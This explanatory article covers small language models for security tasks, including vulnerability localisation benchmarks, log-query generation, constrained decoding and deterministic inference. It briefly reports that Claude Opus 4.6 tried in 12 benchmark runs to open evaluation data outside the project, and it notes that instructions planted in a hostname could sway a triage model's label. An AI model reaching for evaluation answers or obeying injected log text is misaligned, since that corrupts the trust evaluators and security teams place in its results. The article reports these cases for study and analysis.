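Cisco built the test as well as the models. VLoc Bench has 500 tasks from 290 real software repositories (a repository is a project's stored code), covering 147 types of weakness. Vijay and colleagues say that none of the tasks were in the reinforcement-learning data. They ran each language model three times at a temperature of 0.3 and averaged the scores:

| System | Precision | Recall | File F1 |
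|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| Antares-1B | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.190 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Antares-350M | 0.136 | 0.178 | 0.135 |
| Semgrep (rule-based scanner) | 0.091 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| CodeQL (rule-based scanner) | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

The cost difference is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. Antares-3B ran all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, for less than $1 in rental costs. GLM-5.2 took about 50 minutes and cost $12.50, and GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. At Antares' price, a team could scan its code after every change. However, the under-$1 figure covers only the test's running time, and a company that keeps a processor ready all day also pays for idle time.

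The gap of 0.006 between GPT-5.5 and Antares-3B is too small to rank them, because each score comes from only 500 tasks and could have a standard error as high as 0.019. When Vijay and colleagues told Antares-3B to map the project before searching, its score rose by more than that gap, to 0.231.

The set-up of the test also favours Antares. Cisco trained it with the same three tools and a similar limit on commands, while the other models had no such training. GPT-5 scored only 0.048, compared with 0.221 for GPT-5.5 at its default effort, and some of that difference may come from how well each model used the tools. In results that Vijay and colleagues quote for finding ordinary bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.9% with one set of tools and 0.4% with another, on two related test sets.

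With its own tools and no limit on commands, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.284 on VLoc Bench, well above Antares. It cost $3.32 per task, or about $1,658 in total, compared with less than a fifth of a cent per task for Antares-3B. In 12 runs, Opus tried to open evaluation data outside the project, so the researchers had to discard and repeat those runs.

The comparison with CodeQL isn't very informative. CodeQL produced no findings on more than 92% of tasks, mainly because it has to build a project before analysing it and the stored copies lacked the necessary files. A company scanning its own code can usually build it. Semgrep doesn't need to build the project, and its recall was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

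### Do repeated runs agree?

Vijay and colleagues say that GRPO made the models more stable as well as more accurate. They measured this with the standard deviation of the File F1 score over three runs:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-350M | 0.0083 | 0.0031 | 63% |
| Antares-1B | 0.0052 | 0.0030 | 42% |
| Antares-3B | 0.0062 | 0.0022 | 65% |

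Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If GRPO had no effect on the spread and the scores followed a bell curve, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time for the smallest model, 25% for the middle one and 11% for the largest. The standard deviation dropped for all three models, which makes a real effect more likely, but the percentages themselves are very uncertain.

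Even an exact standard deviation would show only how much the average over 500 tasks varies between runs. One run could find the right files in project A and miss them in project B, and the next could do the opposite without changing the average. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.0022 corresponds to about five tasks flipping at random between a perfect score and zero, which would be very consistent. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be about six times as high (at 95% confidence), which corresponds to about 190 such tasks.

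The score also doesn't show whether wrong answers change between runs. A model that submits a different harmless file on every run gets zero each time, so it looks perfectly consistent even though an engineer reading its reports would see a new suspect after every run. Vijay and colleagues describe the trained models as having "stable and repeatable search strategies", but comparing the files submitted for each task across runs would test this better. Three runs per task would be enough for a first estimate.

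### Missed files and false alarms

With an average recall of 0.221, Antares-3B leaves most of the vulnerable files off its list in a typical task. Treating an empty or short list as a sign of safe code would be a serious mistake.

Antares-3B's scores also varied widely around the average. It scored 0.55 on the easiest quarter of tasks and below 0.04 on the hardest. In projects smaller than 100 kilobytes it reached 0.83, but only 20 of the 500 tasks were that small. Nearly half involved projects over 10 megabytes, where suspicious patterns appear in many harmless places. GPT-5.5 did better than Antares-3B on these larger projects. A flaw's severity had little effect on how hard it was to find.

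More searching doesn't solve this. GPT-5.5 improved only slightly with 30 commands instead of 15 and did much worse with 100. Vijay and colleagues think the models struggle to decide where to look and when to stop.

False alarms may be a bigger problem for everyday use, and Cisco has not measured them on clean code. VLoc Bench has a second phase with patched code, where the right answer is to submit nothing, but the published tests do not include it. The training gives reason to expect a poor result, because every project in the reinforcement-learning data contained a vulnerability and the reward discouraged the model from giving up too early. After this training, Antares-1B submitted files in 99.4% of the test tasks, where submitting was the right behaviour because every task contained a vulnerability.

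In real use, Cisco's command-line program can check a project for many types of weakness in one sweep, and most of those types will be absent. Antares-1B submitted an average of about three files per task. If it did the same on clean code, a sweep for 20 types could produce nearly 60 false reports. Cisco intends the results for human review, and a team could estimate the workload beforehand by running the model on code the team has already checked carefully.

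Outside researchers can't repeat the headline result because Cisco kept Antares-3B for internal use. ITPro's *Cisco just launched two cyber-focused small language models* reports that Cisco released the two smaller models, which anyone can download. The better of the two scored 0.209.

### A small model that writes log searches

Detection engineers write queries that search a SIEM's logs for signs of an attack. Writing these queries is another narrow task with a short output, which an engineer can read before using. In *Chain-of-Thought Augmented Fine‑Tuning of a Distilled Llama‑8B Model*, Radah, Chaoui and Saadi (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to turn a plain-language request into a query in the Lucene search language.

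The training data came from 106 detection rules. For each rule, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote six requests, ranging from vague to detailed, and an explanation of how to build the query. The small model learned to write an explanation before the query, using low-rank adaptation to limit the computing resources needed for training.

Security experts graded the queries for 12 test requests on a scale from 1 to 5:

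| Model | Average score for query correctness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without explanations | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuned with explanations | 4.3 |

The averages are calculated from the published scores. Training with explanations improved the results on 11 of the 12 queries, so it probably helped. The evidence that the small model is better than Claude is much weaker. The small model did better on five queries, worse on one and the same on six. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

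The published results table also contains errors. It gives the model before fine-tuning scores of 3.3 to 5 for query correctness, although Radah and colleagues write that its queries were not valid Lucene. Those scores are identical to the fine-tuned model's overall scores, so someone probably copied the wrong column. The improvement from fine-tuning is therefore unknown.

Another error shows how easily a bad training example can go unnoticed. PsExec, a tool for running programs on other computers, installs a service called PSEXESVC by default, and attackers often use it to move through a network. The published example names the service correctly in its explanation but searches for PSEXECSVC in its query. Because of the extra C, the query would run normally but never find the service. If the training data contain the same mistake, the model learned to repeat it. One of the 12 test requests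 was also about PsExec.

A program could catch this kind of error by running each query on logs from a simulated attack and checking whether it finds the right events. This would test queries better than expert grades alone, because a query can look right and still return nothing. The result could also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, as the file lists do for Antares.

### Large models as labellers for small ones

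Some security products must judge billions of events a day, too many for even a small language model to process. The security company Sophos uses large models only during training, to prepare data for much smaller classifiers. Sophos' *Small world* describes three ways to do this, with examples from around 2024.

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns, as well as from ordinary labels. Suppose a crude rule labels a command malicious (1), but the teacher assigns that a probability of only 0.1. If both count equally, the student trains towards 0.55 instead of 1, so a wrong label does less damage. Sophos used this method for a classifier that looks for attackers misusing legitimate Windows programs. It reports fewer false positives and more true positives than its previous model produced, but shows the improvement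 only in a chart.

A large model can also label unlabelled data for training smaller models. Sophos trained a large model on web addresses the company had already sorted into categories, then used it to label many more. Classifiers trained on the enlarged set were nearly as accurate as the large model on new websites. The smallest had about 3 million parameters, roughly 238 times fewer than the large model.

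The third method is to generate examples of attacks that are new to the classifier. Sophos used GPT-4 to build fake shops with fake Facebook login pages. Its existing classifier gave all seven login pages a score of 0.0003, rating them as almost certainly harmless. After further training on the page from just one shop, it gave five of the other six a score of 0.8164 and the last one 0.5001. The five identical scores suggest that the classifier could barely distinguish those pages, so the result is limited evidence that it could recognise a fake page built differently.

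Sophos also checked whether the extra training had damaged performance on ordinary web pages. On 2.9 million real samples from June 2024, accuracy rose slightly, from 97.70% to 97.87%. The test was much larger than the others here and included 1.7 million harmless pages. However, about 40% of the samples were malicious, far more than in normal browsing, and Sophos doesn't give the false-positive rate needed to judge how the classifier would perform in normal use.

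These classifiers are easier to control than a language model. They return a score instead of free text, so they cannot invent an explanation or follow an instruction hidden in a log. They can still make mistakes, including ones they learned from the large model's labels, and an attacker can design a page that avoids detection.

### Fifty test examples

*OpenSOC-AI* (Garware and Zisad, 2026) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to identify the type of attack in a log entry and rate its severity. Training used only 450 log entries and took less than five minutes on one Nvidia T4, an older and fairly cheap processor. The model identified the type of attack correctly in 68% of 50 test entries, and the severity in 58%.

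With 50 examples, the margin of error on the first figure is about 13 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 0.13

The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Halving the margin of error would take about 200 examples. The model is also slow for its size, taking about 1.8 seconds per log entry. At that rate, a billion entries a day would require about 21,000 of these processors, which is why Sophos prefers classifiers with a few million parameters.

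Garware and Zisad report that accuracy rose from 0% before training. The original model described attacks in ordinary sentences, but the scoring program looked for labels such as `THREAT_TYPE`, so it marked every answer wrong. The 0% baseline therefore doesn't show that the model had no knowledge of attacks.

Garware and Zisad (2026) ran into the same problem after retraining the model. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, they scored one set of answers with two programs, one strict and one more flexible. The strict program found no threat types and reported 0% accuracy because the model had written "Threat Type" with a space instead of an underscore. The flexible program reported 76%. Severity accuracy was 58% with both programs, since that label has no space or underscore. Without special training, Claude Sonnet scored 88% on the flexible program.

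The flexible program also grouped detailed attack types into broad categories, which made its 76% easier to reach than the earlier 68%. The two studies give different category counts for their 50 test entries, so the results may not come from the same test. In the first study, the model recognised 8 of 10 brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries many passwords. In the second, it misclassified all four entries labelled "brute force", although it recognised all four attacks on SSH, a remote login service. Its other eight errors were all in reconnaissance and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords).

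Only one of the 50 entries in the second test was harmless, so it can't provide a useful false-positive rate.

In a SOC, the missing underscore would also have kept all of this model's threat types out of a ticketing system that expected `THREAT_TYPE`, even though about three quarters of its answers named the right category of attack.

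## Restricting the form of the output

Most software treats `THREAT_TYPE` and "Threat Type" as different labels, although a person would read them as the same. Suppose a program closes alerts that a model labels "benign" and sends those labelled "malicious" to an analyst. If the model outputs "Probably benign, although the login time is odd", neither rule matches. A looser program that searches for the word "benign" would also match "not benign" and close the alert for a real attack.

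The program needs a field with a fixed name and a short list of possible values. Developers usually ask for JSON, a text format in which a verdict might look like this:

`{"verdict": "benign"}`

A schema defines which fields must appear and what each may contain. Developers can describe the schema in the prompt, check each answer against it and retry if the check fails, or use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate the schema.

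### Asking and retrying

Requesting a format in the prompt works better with some models than with others. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on school maths problems, with answers requested in JSON. The program used to read the answers could not read 0.03% of those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 23% from Llama 3 8B and 60% from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models are more dependable. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but a model near that level would give about 1,600 unusable answers per 10,000 alerts.

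A validator, a short program that compares each answer with the schema, can catch these failures and resend the request. If each attempt independently fails 10% of the time, a limit of three attempts leaves one alert in a thousand without a usable answer and requires an average of 1.11 calls per alert.

Real failures often repeat, however. A log line full of quotation marks may break the JSON every time, and at temperature zero an identical request usually produces the same broken answer. Sending the broken answer back for repair can help. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku reformat unreadable answers, which raised scores in JSON. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, about .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding, notes that retries still add cost and delay and may never succeed.

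### Constrained decoding step by step

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe a fast way to block the wrong tokens. Before the model starts, a program turns the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as text arrives. For the verdict field, the automaton needs only four states:

| State | Text so far | Tokens allowed next |
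|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | `{"verdict": "` |
| 1 | `{"verdict": "` | `benign`, `malicious`, `uncertain` |
| 2 | The same, plus a label | `"}` |
| 3 | The complete object | End of output |

The table treats each piece of text as one token. Real models split some pieces into several tokens, which only adds states. A token is allowed if the automaton can still reach a complete output after reading it. The program works out the allowed tokens for every state in advance, so it doesn't have to check the whole vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2) at each step. Nested JSON also needs a stack to track which brackets are still open.

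The program then repeats these steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The program looks up which tokens the current state allows.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples a token, appends it to the text and moves the automaton to the next state.

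Steps 2 to 4 amount to

p′ᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and mᵢ is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if not. In state 1, the numbers could look like this:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `benign` | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| `malicious` | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| `uncertain` | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| `probably` | 0.15 | 0 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0 |

The probabilities of the three allowed tokens add up to 0.80, so the program divides each by 0.80. "Benign" is still twice as likely as "malicious", but the model can no longer start a sentence with "probably". The extra work per token can be small. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation.

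### What the guarantee covers

A completed output will parse, and every restricted field will contain a value from its list. But generation also stops at a length limit, which can leave an object unfinished. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON Schema standard, and none produced valid output for a 369-field schema for company filings.

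Enforcing a schema may even reduce the share of valid answers. When *The Structured Output Benchmark* enforced its schema on 115 examples, the share of valid answers rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. A program should therefore validate constrained output too, and have a rule for handling missing answers.

The guarantee does not make the values true either. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 for the birth year of the linguist Noam Chomsky and allowed only years starting with 19. It answered 1952, which fits the required form but is 24 years too late. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, no model got more than 80.4% of the values right, and in the enforcement test the schema changed this accuracy by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. The same alert can still get a different valid label on the next run.

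### A schema without "uncertain"

Suppose an alert contains little evidence, and the model gives "uncertain" a probability of 80%, "benign" 12% and "malicious" 8%. If the schema allows only "benign" and "malicious", masking raises their probabilities to 60% and 40%. At temperature zero the output is always "benign", just as it would be if the model had given "benign" a probability close to 100%.

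A proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, shows what went wrong. If y is the correct answer and Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to it, then

P(y with masking) = P(y without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer, because Z is never greater than 1. If "uncertain" is the correct answer and the schema leaves it out, its probability drops to zero.

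Required fields cause the same problem. If a field must contain the attacker's IP address, the model will fill one in even if the log has none, so the schema should also accept an empty value.

### How masking distorts whole answers

Masking works one token at a time, which can change the relative probabilities of longer answers. Suppose a field allows "account compromise" and "malware", but the model's most likely answer is "account lockout", a harmless event that is not on the list. Without masking, the model starts with "account" 70% of the time and follows it with "lockout" 90% of the time. Masking blocks "lockout" and leaves "compromise" as the only way to continue, so the probability of "account compromise" rises from at most 7% to at least 70%.

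| Answer | Without constraint | Masked token by token | Correct proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| account lockout (not allowed) | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| account compromise | 7% | 70% | 19% |
| malware | 30% | 30% | 81% |

The last column keeps the model's ratio of 7 to 30 between the allowed answers, but masking reverses their order. At the first step "account" is allowed, so it keeps its 70%, and after that "compromise" is the only allowed continuation. This is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, since neither allowed answer became less likely than it was without the constraint. Retrying until the answer is on the list would give the correct proportions, but would take 2.7 attempts on average.

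Park, Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked the open model Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. Then they added a grammar (a set of rules for valid text) that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because whenever the model began with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000.

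Their correction multiplies the probability of each token by c, the probability that the model would reach a valid answer if it continued freely from there:

q(token) ∝ p(token) × c(token)

In the alert example, c is 0.1 for "account" and 1 for "malware". The products are 0.07 and 0.30, which renormalise to 19% and 81%. Ordinary masking in effect treats every c above zero as 1.

Computing c exactly is usually impractical because a text can continue in so many ways. Park and colleagues estimate it from repeated samples instead. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask removed, and lowers its estimates of c before the next sample. The first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, so a SOC that takes one verdict per alert would gain nothing from ASAp.

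For a short list of labels, a simpler solution is to compute the probability of each complete label and compare them. Listing the labels in the prompt also helps, since the model is then less likely to start a label that isn't allowed. Another option is to train the model to fit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this improved constrained output by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks, without slowing generation.

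### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues started this dispute by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a set format, although classification often improved. One cause was the order of the fields. On a puzzle about the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before its reasoning in every response, so it never worked through the problem before answering.

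In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The company has an interest in this result, but Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran the tests and largely confirmed it for that model. GPT-4o-mini, however, did worse with an enforced schema on a task about tracking objects as people swap them, scoring 90% against 95% in free text, and 66% against 93% when the prompt included three worked examples.

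Studies from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it:

- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models with their separate reasoning mode turned off. Asking for a format cost 3.9 points of accuracy on average, and masking cost another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost nothing when asked, but enforcing XML on one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, cost 59 points on maths.
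- Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and found that constraints matched or improved the results of open models. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, such as a three-letter answer to a puzzle about four names.
- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement cost 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B.

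Masking itself seems to do little harm to most models if the prompt describes the format and the model can reason before it answers. The exceptions are large enough to justify testing the exact model a team plans to use. Testing is especially important for security models, because Cisco built Foundation-Sec on Llama 3.1 8B, and two of IBM's CyberPal models come from the Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b families. Their extra training may have made them handle constraints better or worse. Very small models may be at more risk, since *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema takes up more of the capacity of a model with under 3 billion parameters.

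### Reasoning first, verdict last

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the verdict. The simplest version requires a free-text "reason" field before the "verdict" field, because a reason written after the verdict can't influence it.

A second version uses two calls, one to analyse the alert and one to put the conclusion into the schema. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy, as did turning on a model's reasoning mode. Using two calls nearly doubles the number of tokens, though, and the second call can copy the conclusion wrongly. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra call in *Thinking Before Constraining* by switching on the constraint when the model produces a trigger token, such as the one that normally ends its answer. In the same group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

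The best way to combine reasoning with JSON output varies by model. On the last-letter puzzle, Qwen3.5 4B scored 72% when it reasoned inside JSON and 89% when it reasoned freely before a constrained second call. Qwen3 8B scored 78% inside JSON and 74% with the two-call method.

Whichever version a team chooses, the model needs enough tokens to finish reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traced an implausibly low early score of 27% for Qwen3 8B to reasoning that had been cut off. In a SOC, the same mistake could produce correctly formatted verdicts from unfinished investigations.

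### Severity labels, techniques and log searches

Severity is the easiest security output to constrain because the list of labels is short and rarely changes. Fields can still contradict each other, as when an answer combines a severity score of 9.1 with the label "low", even though each value is valid on its own. It is safer to ask the model only for the score and let a program derive the label.

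A pattern such as "T followed by four digits" is too loose for ATT&CK technique identifiers because it allows T9999, which does not exist. A list of real identifiers rules out invented ones, but the team has to update it with each ATT&CK release or the schema will block new techniques. Making the field compulsory prevents omissions. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), agents left the technique tag off about one in eight of the detection rules they wrote.

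A model can still return a valid identifier for the wrong technique. For example, if an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the correct technique is T1078 (Valid Accounts), but the model may return T1110 (Brute Force). That answer passes every format check, and an analyst who relies on it will look for failed logins that never happened.

Such errors are common. In *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), GPT-4 returned 11 identifiers for a report about the Lyceum hacking group, and only two matched the eight in the report's own table. That example involves only one report and an old model, but in *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), all eight of the tested methods that use generative language models wrongly predicted T1190, the exploitation of a public-facing application. Up to 79% of false positives across that paper's tests shared an attacker's goal with the nearest correct technique, so they would look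 plausible to a busy analyst.

In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven locally run models identified attack techniques from records of 347 simulated attacks on Linux. The best local set-up included the correct technique in its first five suggestions 67% of the time, and a frontier model in the cloud did 24 to 28 percentage points better. An output schema that allows several ranked candidates would therefore keep some correct answers that a single field would lose.

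For log searches, a grammar of the query language can guarantee correct syntax. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) used Microsoft's parser to check queries in KQL, the language for searching Microsoft's security logs, and found undefined fields and misused operators. A grammar can prevent misused operators, and also undefined fields if it includes the SOC's own table and field names. But the value to search for usually has to remain free text, so a grammar would not have caught the misspelled service name PSEXECSVC in the earlier example.

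### Rules that a schema leaves out

Many useful rules relate one field to another, so teams often add a validator after constrained decoding. In *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails*, Mandal describes such a design, which the security company Aurva uses in its own product. The model must choose one of seven labels, including `insufficient_evidence`, and then write an explanation for high-priority incidents. The validator rejects any explanation that claims to describe a sequence of events but has fewer than two events in its timeline. Other rules require certain kinds of evidence for the most serious labels.

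Aurva does not show rejected explanations to users, but it keeps the validation errors so that engineers can count which rules fail. Mandal gives no accuracy figures and says that a consistent explanation can still be wrong. He also warns that the design does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker who plants instructions in a hostname can't make the model output an eighth label, but may still get it to choose `expected_behavior`.

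## Making the same input give the same output

A fixed output format limits a verdict to the labels on a list, but the same alert can still get "benign" in one run and "malicious" in the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but the model's probabilities can still change slightly between runs. Engineers can prevent those changes too, but doing so slows the system down. The slowdown is not always worthwhile, since a repeatable system can still give the wrong verdict and will give it every time it sees the same input.

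### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

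A model computes its token scores from a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, explain this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the processor splits the sum in two so that none of its cores sit idle. If it contains four, each core takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. On an imaginary computer that keeps three digits, the two orders give different results for 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

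| Requests in the batch | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) | 101 |
| Four | ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100 |

Real rounding errors are much smaller and usually don't change the output, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. If "benign" has a score of 5.0003 and "malicious" 5.0001, an error of 0.0003 can reverse their order. Both probabilities stay very close to 50%, but at temperature zero the verdict changes from "benign" to "malicious".

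A model can give different outputs for the same input because the batch in which the server processes it changes with the server's load. The operations that generate text repeat exactly if the whole batch is the same, but no single user can see or control the load. A SOC that submits an alert during a busy attack and again on a quiet afternoon may therefore get two different answers. A common explanation is that the processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

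### How often the answer changes

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions came from near-ties between candidate tokens later in the text.

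This test used one prompt and one model, and two differently worded answers can still reach the same conclusion. A model that outputs only a label generates a few tokens, so it has few chances to hit a near-tie between candidate tokens. Reasoning before the verdict adds hundreds of tokens, and a different choice at any of them could change the analysis.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities of the leading tokens changed between runs, instead of comparing the text. They ran ten general-knowledge questions 50 times each, in batches with other questions. About 90% of these probabilities barely changed, and the largest changes were in probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

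The underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout. The difference comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)δ

For a δ of 0.1, this gives:

| Probability of "benign" | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 80% | 1.6 percentage points |
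| 99% | 0.1 percentage points |

At temperature zero, only the first of these changes could flip the verdict, because "benign" is still the most likely label at 78.4%. Fu and colleagues expect the effect to matter at higher temperatures too, but the randomness of deliberate sampling will usually hide it. If "benign" has a probability of 60%, about 40% of runs will give another label, and a shift to 62% lowers that only to 38%.

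Larger batches caused more variation. The type of processor and the size of the model made little difference, at least for models of up to 12 billion parameters on a single processor. Fu and colleagues also suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how fragile an answer is, because its token probabilities show where two tokens were almost equally likely. This would take much less computation than running every alert many times.

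Sampling causes far more variation than rounding does. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted an answer as consistent if at least nine of the ten runs agreed. This test is strict, since a model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 90% would pass about 74% of the time, and one that gives it 70% would pass about 15%.

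Pinhanez and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.3, most models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered 50–80% of the questions consistently. Three larger models reached 96–99% on the general-knowledge test. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current small models. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but they tested agents and used temperature zero where they could.

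A stable average can hide this inconsistency. Llama 3 8B Instruct's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points over ten runs, yet it answered about a fifth of the questions inconsistently. The small spread that Cisco reports for Antares after reinforcement learning is also a spread of averages, so it could hide the same problem.

### Keeping the order of addition fixed

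The most direct way to prevent rounding differences is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on the processor, to be batch-invariant. A batch-invariant kernel adds a request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch.

Three operations need this treatment because they add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which each token draws on earlier ones. Attention is the hardest because the processor has to split long texts between its cores to work quickly. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With 1,000 earlier tokens and a piece size of 256, there are three full pieces and one of 232, whatever the load.

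With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, compared with 26 seconds with the standard kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, builds on this work. vLLM, a similar program, also has a batch-invariant mode.

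Every request in a batch goes through the same kernels, so one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down all the others. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer:

| System | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| SGLang, ordinary mode | 931 |
| SGLang, repeatable mode | about 415 |
| LLM-42 | 911 |

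They describe the drop from the first row to the second as a 56% loss, the worst case they report. When they ran thousands of requests to completion, SGLang's repeatable mode lost 24% to 36%.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

LLM-42, a system from Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the model generate text in the usual fast way and then checks it. After a set number of tokens, the same model recomputes those tokens together in a second pass. This pass always has the same size, so the processor adds the numbers in the same order every time. The pass is also fast, because a model can check many tokens in parallel but has to generate them one by one.

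Suppose the fast pass generates "Verdict: benign because the", but the check produces "Verdict:" followed by "malicious". LLM-42 keeps "Verdict:", discards the rest of the fast pass's output and continues from "malicious". It also replaces the intermediate results that the fast pass stored, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. The user sees only text that has passed the check.

This works well if the two passes rarely disagree. In Gond and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens, even when every request needed a repeatable answer. It was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on seven of eight workloads. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check, so a SOC could use it for triage verdicts but not for report drafts.

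Zhao and colleagues, who built a competing system, got much worse results with LLM-42. It threw away 18% of the tokens from Qwen3 8B, 24% from Qwen3 32B and 45% from Qwen3 30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A tiny numerical change may make this last model choose different parameters, which would alter the computation far more than rounding does. When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels. The two groups used different models and each has its own system to promote, so anyone considering LLM-42 should test it on the model they plan to use.

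### Keeping the size of the batch fixed

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the standard fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. Most standard kernels produce the same result for a request wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change.

CoRun first reads each prompt on its own, so no other request can affect that step. It then generates the answers in batches of a fixed size, 256 in the tests, and fills empty places with dummy tokens. It replaces or restricts the few operations whose results depend on a request's position in the batch. It ties the random numbers used for sampling to each request, so they stay the same when the request moves within the batch. The same seed therefore gives the same answer even at temperatures above zero.

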